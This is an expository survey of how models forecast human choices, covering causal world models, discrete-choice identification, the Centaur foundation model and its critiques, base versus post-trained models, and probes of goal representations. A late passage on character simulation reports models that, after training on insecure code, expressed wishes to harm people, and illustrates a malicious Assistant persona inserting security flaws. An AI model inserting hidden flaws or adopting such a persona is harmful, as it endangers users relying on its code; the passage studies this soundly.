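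Suppose people in one group price a 50 percent chance of winning 10 at 3. Expected utility theory fits this price with $u(x) = x^{0.576}$, and a decision tree fits it by predicting 3 for every gamble. If a second group prices the same gamble at 4, both forecasts are wrong by 1. A third group is offered a gamble that pays 20 with 10 percent probability and 10 otherwise, and prices it at 11. Expected utility theory predicts 10.9, while the tree still predicts 3.

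The theory's advantage comes from having a rule that relates one gamble to another, and a formula without a utility function could supply one too. For example, "take the smaller prize, then add 60 percent of the expected gain above it" also gives 3 for the original gamble, and gives 10.6 for the new one. So these results support building structure into a model when the situations will change. A theory of what people want is one good source of that structure, but there are others.

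### What a robust forecaster must have learned

Researchers supplied the structure in both the driving simulation and the gambles. Cuzzolin (2026) suggests in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that a theory of mind could help machines predict behavior in rare situations. But Cuzzolin notes that if a machine also has to learn its theories from observation, how those theories could make up for a lack of observations is an open question.

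Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any system that copes with a wide enough range of new conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

A causal model is a diagram of which variables influence which, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. It can predict what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable, which correlations alone can't. Suppose 60 percent of the walkers at a corner turn left, but 90 percent of those with luggage do, because most of them are catching a train. If someone hands every walker a suitcase, 60 percent will still turn left. A forecaster who has learned only that walkers with luggage usually turn left will predict 90 percent.

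Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision, which earns a score. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible. If its regret is at most $\delta$ under every intervention in a large set, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the probabilities in the causal model, with an error that grows roughly in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. If the agent is always optimal, the reconstruction is exact. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out good decisions for all these interventions.

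The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Say the agent is a forecaster who bets on left or right and earns a point for being correct. An experimenter announces that, with probability $q$, a guard will force the walker to turn right. If walkers would otherwise turn left with probability $p$, the chance of a left turn is now $(1-q)p$. The best bet switches from left to right when this falls to one half, at $q^*$, so

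$$p = \frac{1}{2(1 - q^*)}.$$

A forecaster who switches at $q^* = 1/6$ is acting as if $p$ were 0.6. The experimenter then repeats the test after announcing that everyone will receive a suitcase. If the forecaster still switches at 1/6, they are betting, correctly, as if luggage doesn't cause left turns. If they switch at 4/9 instead, they are acting as if $p$ were 0.9, and will lose points. With enough such tests, the experimenter can recover the whole diagram, including variables the forecaster never observes.

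The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent has to do well under interventions on every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of them.
- It knows which intervention has taken place. This makes the result stronger, since coping with unannounced changes is harder.
- The scoring rule is known and stays the same, and the best decision depends on the state of the environment.
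- The decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines the score. A forecast of a stranger's route meets this condition, but the merging robot's plan doesn't.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes cases where the numbers happen to cancel exactly.

Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case. The result also requires an agent to be robust to every intervention, and this requirement is harder to relax. No forecaster of human behavior has had to be that robust, and Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would have learned only part of the causal model.

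### Would "goal" be one of the variables?

There is a good case that a model of the walkers would have to represent their goals. Wanting to catch a train causes people both to carry luggage and to turn left. Richens and Everitt require the list of variables to include every common cause, so something in the model has to represent this one. That variable would also have to work the way a goal does. When roadworks close the left-hand pavement, the same state of the variable has to go with turning right, because that is now the way to the station.

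However, the theorem doesn't determine which variables describe a person. It assumes a list of variables that includes all the common causes, and more than one list can meet that condition. A complete description of the walker's brain would qualify too, and it might contain no single variable for the goal of catching a train. Nozick's Martians would have a causal model of this kind. The theorem implies that they would need an accurate model of whatever produces behavior, but not that they would need to describe it in terms of goals.

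The reconstructed model may also lack a planner. It could be a table with one row for "station-goer, road open" and another for "station-goer, road closed", each giving the probability of turning left. Such a table is a valid causal model of the corner, but it can't predict what station-goers will do when a gas leak closes the whole street unless someone adds a row for that. The theorem concerns only the information in the forecaster's decisions, so it leaves open whether the forecaster has an internal component that represents the goal.

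If a commuter turns left purely out of habit, a forecaster would need to model what strengthens or breaks that habit to predict the commuter's behavior reliably when their life changes. Modeling the commuter's goals would add little.

### When the data are enough without the reward function

Despite the Lucas critique, a forecaster can predict how someone will respond to some changes without first finding their true reward function. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which forecasts under new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the existing data.

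If commuters drive on 60 percent of days, take the bus on 30 percent and cycle on 10 percent, these shares determine only the differences between the payoffs under the logit formula. Driving is worth 1.79 more than cycling, and the bus is worth 1.10 more. The payoff of cycling could be any number. Account A in the table sets it at 0, and account B sets it at −3.

| Change | Forecast | Account A | Account B |
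|---|---|---|---|
| A toll lowers the payoff of driving by 1 | Share who drive | 36% | 36% |
| The bus service closes | Share who drive | 86% | 86% |
| The payoff of driving halves | Share who drive | 38% | 73% |
| A train opens, with a payoff midway between car and bus | Share who take the train | 30% | 30% |
| A train opens, with a payoff of 1 | Share who take the train | 21% | 85% |

A toll of a known size changes the difference between driving and cycling by the same amount in both accounts, so their forecasts agree. They also agree when an option disappears, because the differences between the remaining options stay the same. But halving the payoff of driving lowers it from 1.79 to 0.90 in account A and raises it from −1.21 to −0.60 in account B, so A predicts less driving and B predicts more, even though both fit the old data equally well.

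A new option is predictable if its payoff is a suitable mixture of the payoffs of existing options, like the train midway between car and bus. This explains how McFadden could forecast BART ridership. He assumed that the value of a train depends on the same features as the value of a car or a bus, and estimated the weight of each feature from existing trips. If people had liked or hated trains for some other reason, he couldn't have learned that from those trips.

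These forecasts still depend on a good deal of theory. Kalouptsidi and colleagues assume that people choose the option with the highest payoff, that the random part of each payoff has a known distribution, and that the forecaster knows how much people discount the future. The forecaster therefore doesn't need the full reward function but still needs a planner, meaning a model of how people choose given their rewards.

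Fewer forecasts are possible when today's choice affects tomorrow's situation. With $A$ actions and $X$ situations there are $AX$ payoffs, but the data supply only $(A-1)X$ independent choice probabilities, which are too few to determine the payoffs. The data still determine a forecast if a fixed, known amount is added to a payoff. They also do if an option is removed, provided the remaining options lead to the same situations as before. They generally don't if what an action leads to changes.

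The roadworks at the street corner are a change of that kind. A woman who turns left every morning may want to reach the station, or she may just like the street. Both explanations fit her past behavior. If the left turn no longer leads to the station, the first implies that she will turn right and the second that she won't. The goal-based forecaster got the right answer because it assumed that people walk there to reach places, which the records of left turns don't establish.

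Assumptions about the form of the payoffs can fill the gap, if they are correct. Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested some on a model of American farmland, in which owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier version of the model assumed that some costs of switching land use were zero, because the planting data couldn't determine them. Evidence from land sale prices contradicted this assumption. The original and corrected models still gave the same forecast of how land use would respond to a lasting change in crop returns. But their forecasts for an increase in the cost of replanting, similar to a tax on fertilizer, differed and could even be in opposite directions.

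Data that can't determine a single forecast may still limit it to a range. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) shows how to calculate the range of forecasts consistent with the data and the forecaster's assumptions. If the commuters' payoff for cycling is between −3 and 0, then between 38 and 73 percent of them will still drive after the payoff of driving is halved. More records of their ordinary trips would not narrow that range.

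## Language models as predictors of human choices

The networks in the earlier tests each learned to forecast one kind of behavior, such as driving or chess. A language model can forecast any behavior that someone can describe in words, and the description can include the person's goal. The instructions for a psychology experiment often state this goal. For example, a participant choosing between two slot machines reads that the goal is to win as many points as possible. Researchers can give a language model the same instructions, then remove them to see whether its forecasts get worse.

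### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built an influential predictor of this kind. They gathered data from 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, and turned each participant's session into text. The text begins with the instructions, then describes what the participant saw on each trial, which key they pressed and, in many experiments, what they won or lost. The experiments include gambles, memory tests, slot-machine games and the two-step task.

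Binz and colleagues used this text to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, which means they trained the existing model further on a narrower set of data. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained additional ones equal to 0.15 percent of the total. Only errors in predicting participants' responses counted during training. The resulting model, Centaur, is therefore a pattern-based predictor, trained much like a behavior-cloning policy, even though its input often states the participant's goal.

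The researchers trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average log penalty was 0.44 per response, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for models that psychologists had written for particular kinds of experiment, such as prospect theory for gambles. Always giving the actual choice a probability of 64 percent would result in a penalty of 0.44, and always giving it 57 percent would result in 0.56. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

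The comparison somewhat favored Centaur. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually fit specialized models to each participant separately. Here, each specialized model had to use one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could read a participant's earlier choices and adjust to that person's habits.

### Unfamiliar experiments

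Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data. One replaced the spaceships in the two-step task's story with magic carpets. Another added a third option to a two-option game. A third tested logical reasoning, which the training data didn't cover. The table gives the average log penalties.

| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
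| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur had the lowest penalty each time. However, guessing evenly among three options gives a penalty of 1.10, so the specialized model in the second row was hardly better than guessing. Its parameters came from the two-option game and did not transfer to the three-option one, which makes it a weak baseline. Its failure also shows that a hand-written theory of how people choose doesn't guarantee good forecasts in a new situation.

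A broader test gave less encouraging results. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned 14 smaller language models on Centaur's training data. On new participants in familiar experiments, even a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their copy of Centaur, and all 14 beat the best model without fine-tuning. But on 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of the 14 beat the best model without fine-tuning. The best of their eight main models had a lower penalty there than that model (0.79 against 0.87), so some of what it had learned transferred. Most of the 14 were smaller than the model without fine-tuning, and larger models consistently did better on new experiments.

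### Removing the task from the prompt

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs information about the participant's goal to predict their choices. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had beaten the specialized models by the most, and either deleted the instructions but kept the record of the session, deleted everything except the keys the participant had pressed, or replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J.

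Given only the keys participants pressed, Centaur still beat the specialized models on two of the four tasks. It beat them on all four when it had the record without instructions or the record with the misleading instruction. But its forecasts were significantly better with the full text than in any other condition. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

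The results support the narrower conclusion that Centaur can forecast well without being told the task. With the instructions deleted, the record still contains information about the task. In one of the four tasks, participants decide whether to plant trees in two gardens. The record describes each tree, shows whether the participant planted it, and gives the points they won or would have won. Anyone reading a few dozen such lines could work out that the participant was trying to plant the trees that earn points.

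Ignoring the order to choose J also makes sense for a forecaster. The participant in the record presses other keys too, so they evidently aren't following the order. A model that obeyed it by predicting J every time would make worse forecasts.

Centaur's success with keys alone is harder to explain by an understanding of the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of Centaur's advantage to sequential dependence, meaning that a person's next choice is related to their earlier ones. Centaur beat specialized models even when it was given no task, and did worse than those models on other tasks when it couldn't see the earlier choices. In two experiments where Centaur had to predict each response separately, it only matched the specialized models.

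A pattern-based predictor would use sequential dependence between choices, but goals can produce that dependence. A person who wants points will keep pressing C while it earns many points. A long run of C's therefore suggests that C has been earning many points, even to a forecaster who can't see them, and the best forecast is another C. Habit could also produce the same run, and a forecaster can't tell which caused it from the key presses alone.

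### What the models rely on

Four tasks on which Centaur did unusually well may not represent the other experiments. Oh and Gobet removed information from the text of 27 experiments and measured how much of their models' advantage over guessing survived. With $k$ possible responses, guessing evenly gives a penalty of $\ln k$, so they calculated

$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{full}}},$$

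where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the penalty with the full text and $L_{\text{reduced}}$ the penalty after removing something. For example, if a model choosing between two responses has a penalty of 0.45 with the full text and 0.49 without the instructions, it keeps 84 percent of its advantage. The table gives the averages.

| What the model received | Advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Full text | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
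| A list of possible responses, with placeholders for what the participant saw and won | −12% |
| A list of possible responses and the participant's earlier choices | −26% |

The placeholders were phrases such as "some points" and "a shape". A negative figure means the forecasts were worse than guessing. Most of the models' advantage therefore depended on what participants saw and the outcomes of their choices, which a person pursuing points would also respond to. The instructions mattered much less. Choice histories alone were enough on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

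Oh and Gobet did not retrain their models on the reduced texts, so the negative figures partly reflect unfamiliar input. A model trained from the start on choices alone would learn to do at least as well as guessing, and perhaps much better. The experiment shows which information these models use when they have all of it, but not how predictable people are from their past choices alone.

### Changing only the goal

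A direct test of whether Centaur uses goals would change only the participant's goal. Deleting the instructions removes the rules along with the goal, and telling the model to choose J specifies a key rather than something a person might want.

The horizon task, one of the slot-machine games in Centaur's training data, would suit such a test. For the first four trials of each game, the experimenter tells the participant which machine to play, so these trials reveal something about the machines' payouts but nothing about the participant's goal. Suppose machine B has given more points per play. A forecaster should expect the participant to favor B on the next trial if the instructions say to win as many points as possible, and the other machine if they say to win as few as possible. A predictor that had learned only that people favor the machine with the higher payouts would give the same forecast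 in both cases. Later trials would be less informative, because the participant's own choices would by then have revealed the goal.

Researchers would also need to run the reversed game with people, since some participants would forget the unusual goal or find it hard to act on. A model that switched perfectly to choosing the worse machine might predict their choices poorly.

### Running Centaur on its own choices

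In the tests so far, Centaur predicted each choice from the participant's real earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues also had Centaur generate whole sessions, with each prediction added to the input for the next. In the game they used, one machine pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, until the two swap after 50 trials. A forecaster with the copycat problem always repeats the last choice. It will be right on most trials for a player who adapts to the swap, but it will never switch machines when it generates the session itself.

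Similarly, Centaur predicted individual choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it switched machines less clearly after the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's runs looked more like those of the player that generated the data, although that player was a simple learning program, not a person.

The evidence from the horizon task conflicts. People explore more when they have six free choices left than when they have one, because they have more time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect when Centaur played the task itself. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored about as much as people and won about as many points (54.1 for Centaur, 52.8 for people). The two groups measured play differently, and players with similar average scores can still differ in when they explore. In a card-sorting test outside the training data,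 Centaur did worse than a specialized model both at predicting people's next choices and at playing like them.

### Prediction without a theory

Several psychologists object to Centaur on broader grounds. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that its developers never subjected it to severe tests and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that Centaur could be trained to reproduce behavior no person shows, such as remembering long lists better than short ones, which a theory of human memory should rule out.

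These objections count more against Centaur as an explanation of the mind than as a forecaster. A forecaster doesn't need to rule out behavior that never happens. But implausible output in altered experiments does matter for forecasting, because it suggests that Centaur may stop predicting accurately if conditions change enough.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question whether accurate forecasts require training on human choices. They gave other language models a description of how the two-step task works but did not train them on it. Some of these models fit people's choices about as well as Centaur.

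For *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings but received no response before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the magazine that the findings don't refute the wider program but do "shift the burden of proof" to Centaur's defenders. Oh and Gobet have since met part of that burden for smaller models of the same kind by showing that these models use the content of the experiments.

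### Base models and assistants

Centaur started from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The assistants most people use have had further training, called post-training, to give responses that people rate as helpful and appropriate. Assistants are better at following a request to predict someone's behavior, so they might seem to be better forecasters.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 base models with assistant versions from the same developers. The main test covered 10,050 decisions by people playing multi-round games. In a bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value with each round. For each decision, the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each option. The model in each pair whose probabilities correlated better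 with the actual decisions counted as the better predictor. The researchers excluded pairs that rarely gave a valid answer and pairs in which both models forecast very poorly.

| Setting | Wins for base models | Wins for assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-option games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-option games | 14 | 57 |
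| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted human choices better than assistants in 213 of 235 comparisons on repeated games, but assistants did better on games played once and on lotteries. The same reversal occurred within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, assistants won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round onward base models won 82 to 4.

The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the base models' lead. They still won five comparisons for every one they lost when both versions received identical plain text, and they kept their lead when the models were explicitly asked what a human would do. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the typical gap in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the repeated two-option games.

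Shapira and colleagues think that post-training shifts a model toward behavior that people approve of. In theory, a standard form of this training turns a base model's probabilities into

$$\pi_{\text{assistant}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\, \exp\!\big(r(a)/\lambda\big),$$

where $r(a)$ is how highly raters would score response $a$ and $\lambda$ limits the shift. This is the same rule that combined imitation with search in board games. There, the added term was the value of a move to the player. Here, it is the approval of someone outside the game.

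Suppose 40 percent of players retaliate after an unfair offer, and a base model predicts this correctly. If raters' preference for cooperation makes $r/\lambda$ one unit higher for cooperation than for retaliation, the assistant will assign retaliation a probability of only 20 percent. Its average log penalty will be 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the base model. The shift would not reduce accuracy, and might improve it, where people mostly do what others approve of. Shapira and colleagues did not measure $r$, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

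In one-shot games, the assistants' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The base models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.28. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.62, higher than either set of predictions, so predictions closer to the equilibrium could be more accurate.

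The participants in the repeated games played against language models, usually without knowing it, so the results might differ for games between people. The results also cover only models whose developers publish the base version, which excludes many of the strongest assistants.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that post-training consistently made models worse at matching human behavior, across model families and sizes. The paper introduces Psych-201, a dataset about 3.5 times the size of the one used to train Centaur. The gap between base and post-trained models was wider in newer generations, even though the base models kept improving. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the gap was widest for language tasks and reasoning.

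The assistants' wins on lotteries and one-shot games don't fit this pattern well. The choice of score may be one reason. Binz and colleagues used negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, while a correlation can stay high even when a model is overconfident about everything. An assistant could correctly rank the lotteries by how many people would take each one and still give probabilities much too extreme.

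### Expecting people to be too rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices in Peterson and colleagues' large collection of gambles. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they mostly predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices.

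GPT-4o's forecasts were roughly right about the goal, since the participants presumably did want money. The error was in what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, the process that turns goals into choices. The forecasts fit people who calculate better than the participants did. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its forecasts became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

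Reasoning also made the forecasts too confident. A model that reasoned first gave the same answer every time, so its forecast for each pair of gambles was in effect 0 or 100 percent. If 60 percent of people choose a gamble and the forecast is 100 percent, the squared error is 0.16. The models' average squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.20, compared with about 0.011 for the unconstrained network trained on choices from the same collection. The answer format accounts for some of this difference, but the models showed a similar bias toward expected value when asked what percentage of people would choose each gamble.

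Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions of human choices were much less rational but still poor. GPT-4 Turbo's answers fit a mixture of two rules, one that treats probabilities correctly and one that ignores them. Because the predictions were poor, the drop in rationality is not evidence of a better model of human error.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference by describing people's choices among sets of objects and asking the models what those people preferred. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. Human observers also tend to assume that others choose rationally, just as the observers in Gershman and colleagues' map experiment expected commuters to take a new shortcut. So a language model can closely match people's explanations of behavior while forecasting the behavior itself badly. Human judges who evaluate forecasts by how plausible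 they sound could miss the errors, because the judges may make the same mistake.

These models date from 2024. Current ones may forecast gambles better, but that needs testing, because the gap between base models and assistants has widened in newer generations.

### Predicting one person across tasks

A "digital twin" is a model meant to predict what one particular person would do. Centaur does this within a session, where it can use the participant's earlier choices to predict the next one. A useful digital twin would also have to use what it had learned about someone in one situation to predict what they would do in another.

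The two large datasets, Psych-101 and Psych-201, can't show whether these models infer preferences that apply across tasks. Oh and Gobet point out that each participant appears in only one experiment. A model may learn that a woman keeps choosing a sure payment over a gamble, and predict her next choice well. But the data don't record whether she also sticks with a familiar slot machine when she could try a new one. If she does, a model that had inferred a general dislike of uncertainty might predict this from her choices about gambles, while a model that had learned only how she responds to gambles would have no basis for predicting it. Testing for this difference requires data from the same people in several different experiments.

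## What predictors represent internally about goals

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it has inferred what a person wants. They record its internal activity while it makes forecasts and check whether any of that activity represents a goal.

### Why a predictor might learn about goals unasked

Goals are a compact way to describe behavior, so a network trained only to predict people may learn to represent their goals. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023), Sutskever argued that a system trained to predict people could surpass them, because predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) well enough means understanding the reality that produced it. That reality includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a model could deduce these from text.

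*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives a newer version of the argument. It includes a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. He gives her a lukewarm reference. The paper argues that writing this story requires modeling what Linda and David believe, want and intend.

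Predicting a single story doesn't necessarily require modeling a character's goals. Fiction is full of rivals who quietly betray each other, and a network could follow that pattern without tracking what David wants. A better test would change one fact, such as David having turned the job down last week, and see whether the reference gets warmer. If a network passed many tests like this, for unusual wants as well as common ones, its success would be hard to explain without something inside it that functions as a representation of goals.

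The general argument has a similar gap. A network infers a person's goal from the history it has already received, so its estimate of the goal adds no information and is only a shortcut to a good forecast. Training may not find that shortcut, and a simpler one may do just as well on the training data. In the corridor between the café and the library, a network can match the inverse planner's forecasts by keeping a running count of how many more steps the walker has taken one way than the other. A network that kept only this count would not represent either place or anyone's wish to reach it.

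### What a probe can show

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. The usual kind computes $w^\top h$, where $h$ is the list of numbers describing the activity and $w$ is a list of weights trained to make the result match the quantity. Researchers often score the match with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

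A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The network's activity may consist of hundreds of numbers, and a probe may be able to read many quantities from them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that a standard probe doesn't show which of these the network relies on. In the corridor, a probe could read the log odds of the café goal (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the library's) from the step-counting network with an $R^2$ of 1, because the log odds are proportional to the count.

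The probe provides better evidence if it outperforms one trained on the network's raw input. Otherwise, the network may just be passing that input along. The step-counting network would fail this comparison because a probe could add up the steps in the raw input just as well.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the representation and seeing whether the forecast changes. If researchers raised the count from 0 to 2 inside the step-counting network, the probability of another step toward the café would rise from 0.5 to 0.676. This would show that the network uses the count, but not that the count represents a goal. If the café moved to the library's end of the corridor, the network would still make the same forecasts.

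Researchers could use the same methods to test whether a chess network such as Maia looks ahead. They could try to read a player's move after next from the network's activity and compare the result with a probe on the board position alone. They could then alter the network's representation of that later move and see whether the forecast for the current move changes.

### ToMnet

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained a network, ToMnet, to predict the behavior of simulated agents. One part of ToMnet turns an agent's past behavior into a short list of numbers that summarizes the agent. Another part combines this summary with the current scene to predict what the agent will do. The design doesn't require the summary to represent what the agent wants.

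The agents moved around a grid with randomly placed walls and four colored objects. Each agent had its own rewards for the objects, usually concentrated on one of them, and planned the best route. When ToMnet summarized each agent in two numbers, the summaries clustered by the object the agent preferred, even when ToMnet had been trained only to predict the next step.

ToMnet also learned to account for the effort of moving. For a fifth of the agents in one experiment, the penalty for moving was so high that they generally went for the nearest object. ToMnet predicted that an agent seen taking a long route to the orange object would go for the orange one again from any starting point, but that an agent seen taking a short route to the green one would usually go for whatever was nearby.

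In a harder test, the agents were neural networks. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both. ToMnet needed a longer summary to predict these agents well, and the researchers found no structure in the eight numbers it used. They then added a penalty that limited how much information the summary could carry. With the penalty, two of the numbers represented the agent's type, two represented its preferred object, and four went unused. For blind agents, the summary left out the preferred object, presumably because an agent that can't see the objects can't act much on its preference.

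The new summaries also split the agents without memory into two groups. The researchers compared ToMnet's forecasts for the two and discovered that one group explored by following walls on the right and the other by following walls on the left.

This is good evidence that a predictor can learn what agents prefer from their behavior alone. But preferences were unusually useful for prediction in this experiment. In the first version, agents differed in almost nothing but their preferred object. The walls and objects also changed between episodes, so no agent had a fixed route that ToMnet could learn instead. Most of the phone users in Song et al.'s study, by contrast, kept returning to the same places.

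### Building in beliefs and preferences

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) presents a network with separate variables for beliefs and preferences. It predicts which of 24 places a simulated pedestrian is heading for. Each pedestrian prefers some places to others and may wrongly believe that some are closed. The network estimates these preferences and beliefs from the pedestrian's earlier trips, then forecasts the destination using only these estimates and the current path. During training, the simulator supplied the true preferences and beliefs.

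The table shows how often each predictor named the right destination when pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that did not occur in training.

| Predictor | After half the path | After the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Network given the current path only | 26% | 43% |
| Network also given earlier trips | 26% | 41% |
| Same, also trained to estimate beliefs and preferences | 28% | 44% |
| Network that must forecast from those estimates | 34% | 52% |
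| Inverse planner designed for this simulator | 34% | 94% |

The network that received the pedestrians' earlier trips but not their true beliefs and preferences had to learn on its own what mattered in those trips. It did no better than the network without the trips, so it doesn't seem to have learned useful representations of the pedestrians. However, with only 2,040 training episodes, it had little chance to learn them.

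Researchers can easily edit a network's estimates of a person's preferences and beliefs when those variables are built into it. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a preference for one other kind of place, such as places to eat, the predicted probability of the pedestrian going to that kind of place rose by 34 percentage points on average. When they changed the pedestrian's estimated beliefs to mark the destination as closed, the network was less likely to predict that the pedestrian would go there.

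However, removing the belief variable changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in the standard tests, while removing preferences lowered it much more. The pedestrians' beliefs did affect where they went, but each pedestrian was wrong about at most five of the 24 places. A variable can cause behavior and still improve forecasts so little that training puts hardly any pressure on a model to represent it.

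### What driving networks know about other cars

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* examines networks that were not built to estimate anyone's mental state. One learned to drive by copying recorded drivers, and another by trial and error in simulation. A third, SMART, forecasts the movements of several vehicles at once. The paper tests whether probes can extract another vehicle's position one to four seconds later from the networks' internal representations, to within a square 12.5 meters across.

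The probes did better than probes trained on the raw input, so the networks had computed something about where other cars were going. In the copying network, the advantage was greatest for easy cases, such as cars driving straight, and much smaller for turning cars. The advantage stopped growing after about 10,000 training scenes.

The information often came too late to prevent a crash. In simulated collisions, the copying network's activity clearly singled out the area close to its own car only in the last second. The trial-and-error network showed a similar delay, although it crashed too rarely to give much data. Both networks also drove worse when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. They apparently depended on other traffic in ways unrelated to avoiding it.

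The researchers then changed the networks' internal forecasts of other vehicles and used another probe to read each network's plan for its own car. The plan changed in 113 of 181 cases. When they corrected a mistaken forecast, the plan often returned to a safer path. This is evidence that the networks use their forecasts of other cars. But only 34 of the cases involved a correction, and the safer path was a probe's reading of the network's plan, not a path a car drove.

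Finding a car's future position represented in a network doesn't show that the network represents the driver's goal, because the car's speed and direction largely determine where it will be in a second, whatever the driver wants. To look for goals, researchers could probe the network for the exit a driver is heading for while the car's movement still fits several exits. They could then block the road to that exit and see whether the network forecasts a detour to the same exit.

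### Characters in language models

Marks and colleagues use the argument about modeling writers to explain how AI assistants behave. On their account, a language model learns during its initial training to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users of an AI assistant mostly interact with that character.

The later training then works rather like inverse planning, with characters $c$ in place of goals. If developers train the model to give answer $y$ to request $x$, it shifts toward the characters who would have answered that way:

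$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c).$$

Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 1 percent to a malicious Assistant and 99 percent to a helpful one. If a malicious Assistant slips security flaws into code half the time and a helpful one does so 1 percent of the time, a single example of flawed code raises the probability of a malicious Assistant to 34 percent. If the user asked for flawed code, both would provide it, so the probability stays at 1 percent.

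Real models show this pattern. Marks and colleagues describe how models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people, unless the training requests had asked for such code. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. It had learned something about a character and could act on it, which is more than extending a record of past actions.

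Some patterns of activity inside the model are strong when a person in a text is being secretive, sarcastic or sycophantic. When researchers inject one of these patterns, the Assistant behaves the same way. So the model uses the same representations for people in texts and for the Assistant. But they represent traits rather than goals. A forecaster who knows only that David is secretive can't infer that he wants Linda's job. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains.

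Research on whether language models track characters' beliefs has mostly used written tests. In a typical test, a character leaves the room and misses something that the reader sees happen. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that such tests have given varied results. Doering and colleagues cite early reports that models did about as well as people, followed by findings that they failed when researchers altered the tests. A model that kept track of what each character had seen should cope with small changes to a story. The failures are therefore evidence against such tracking in the models of that time, but newer models may do better.

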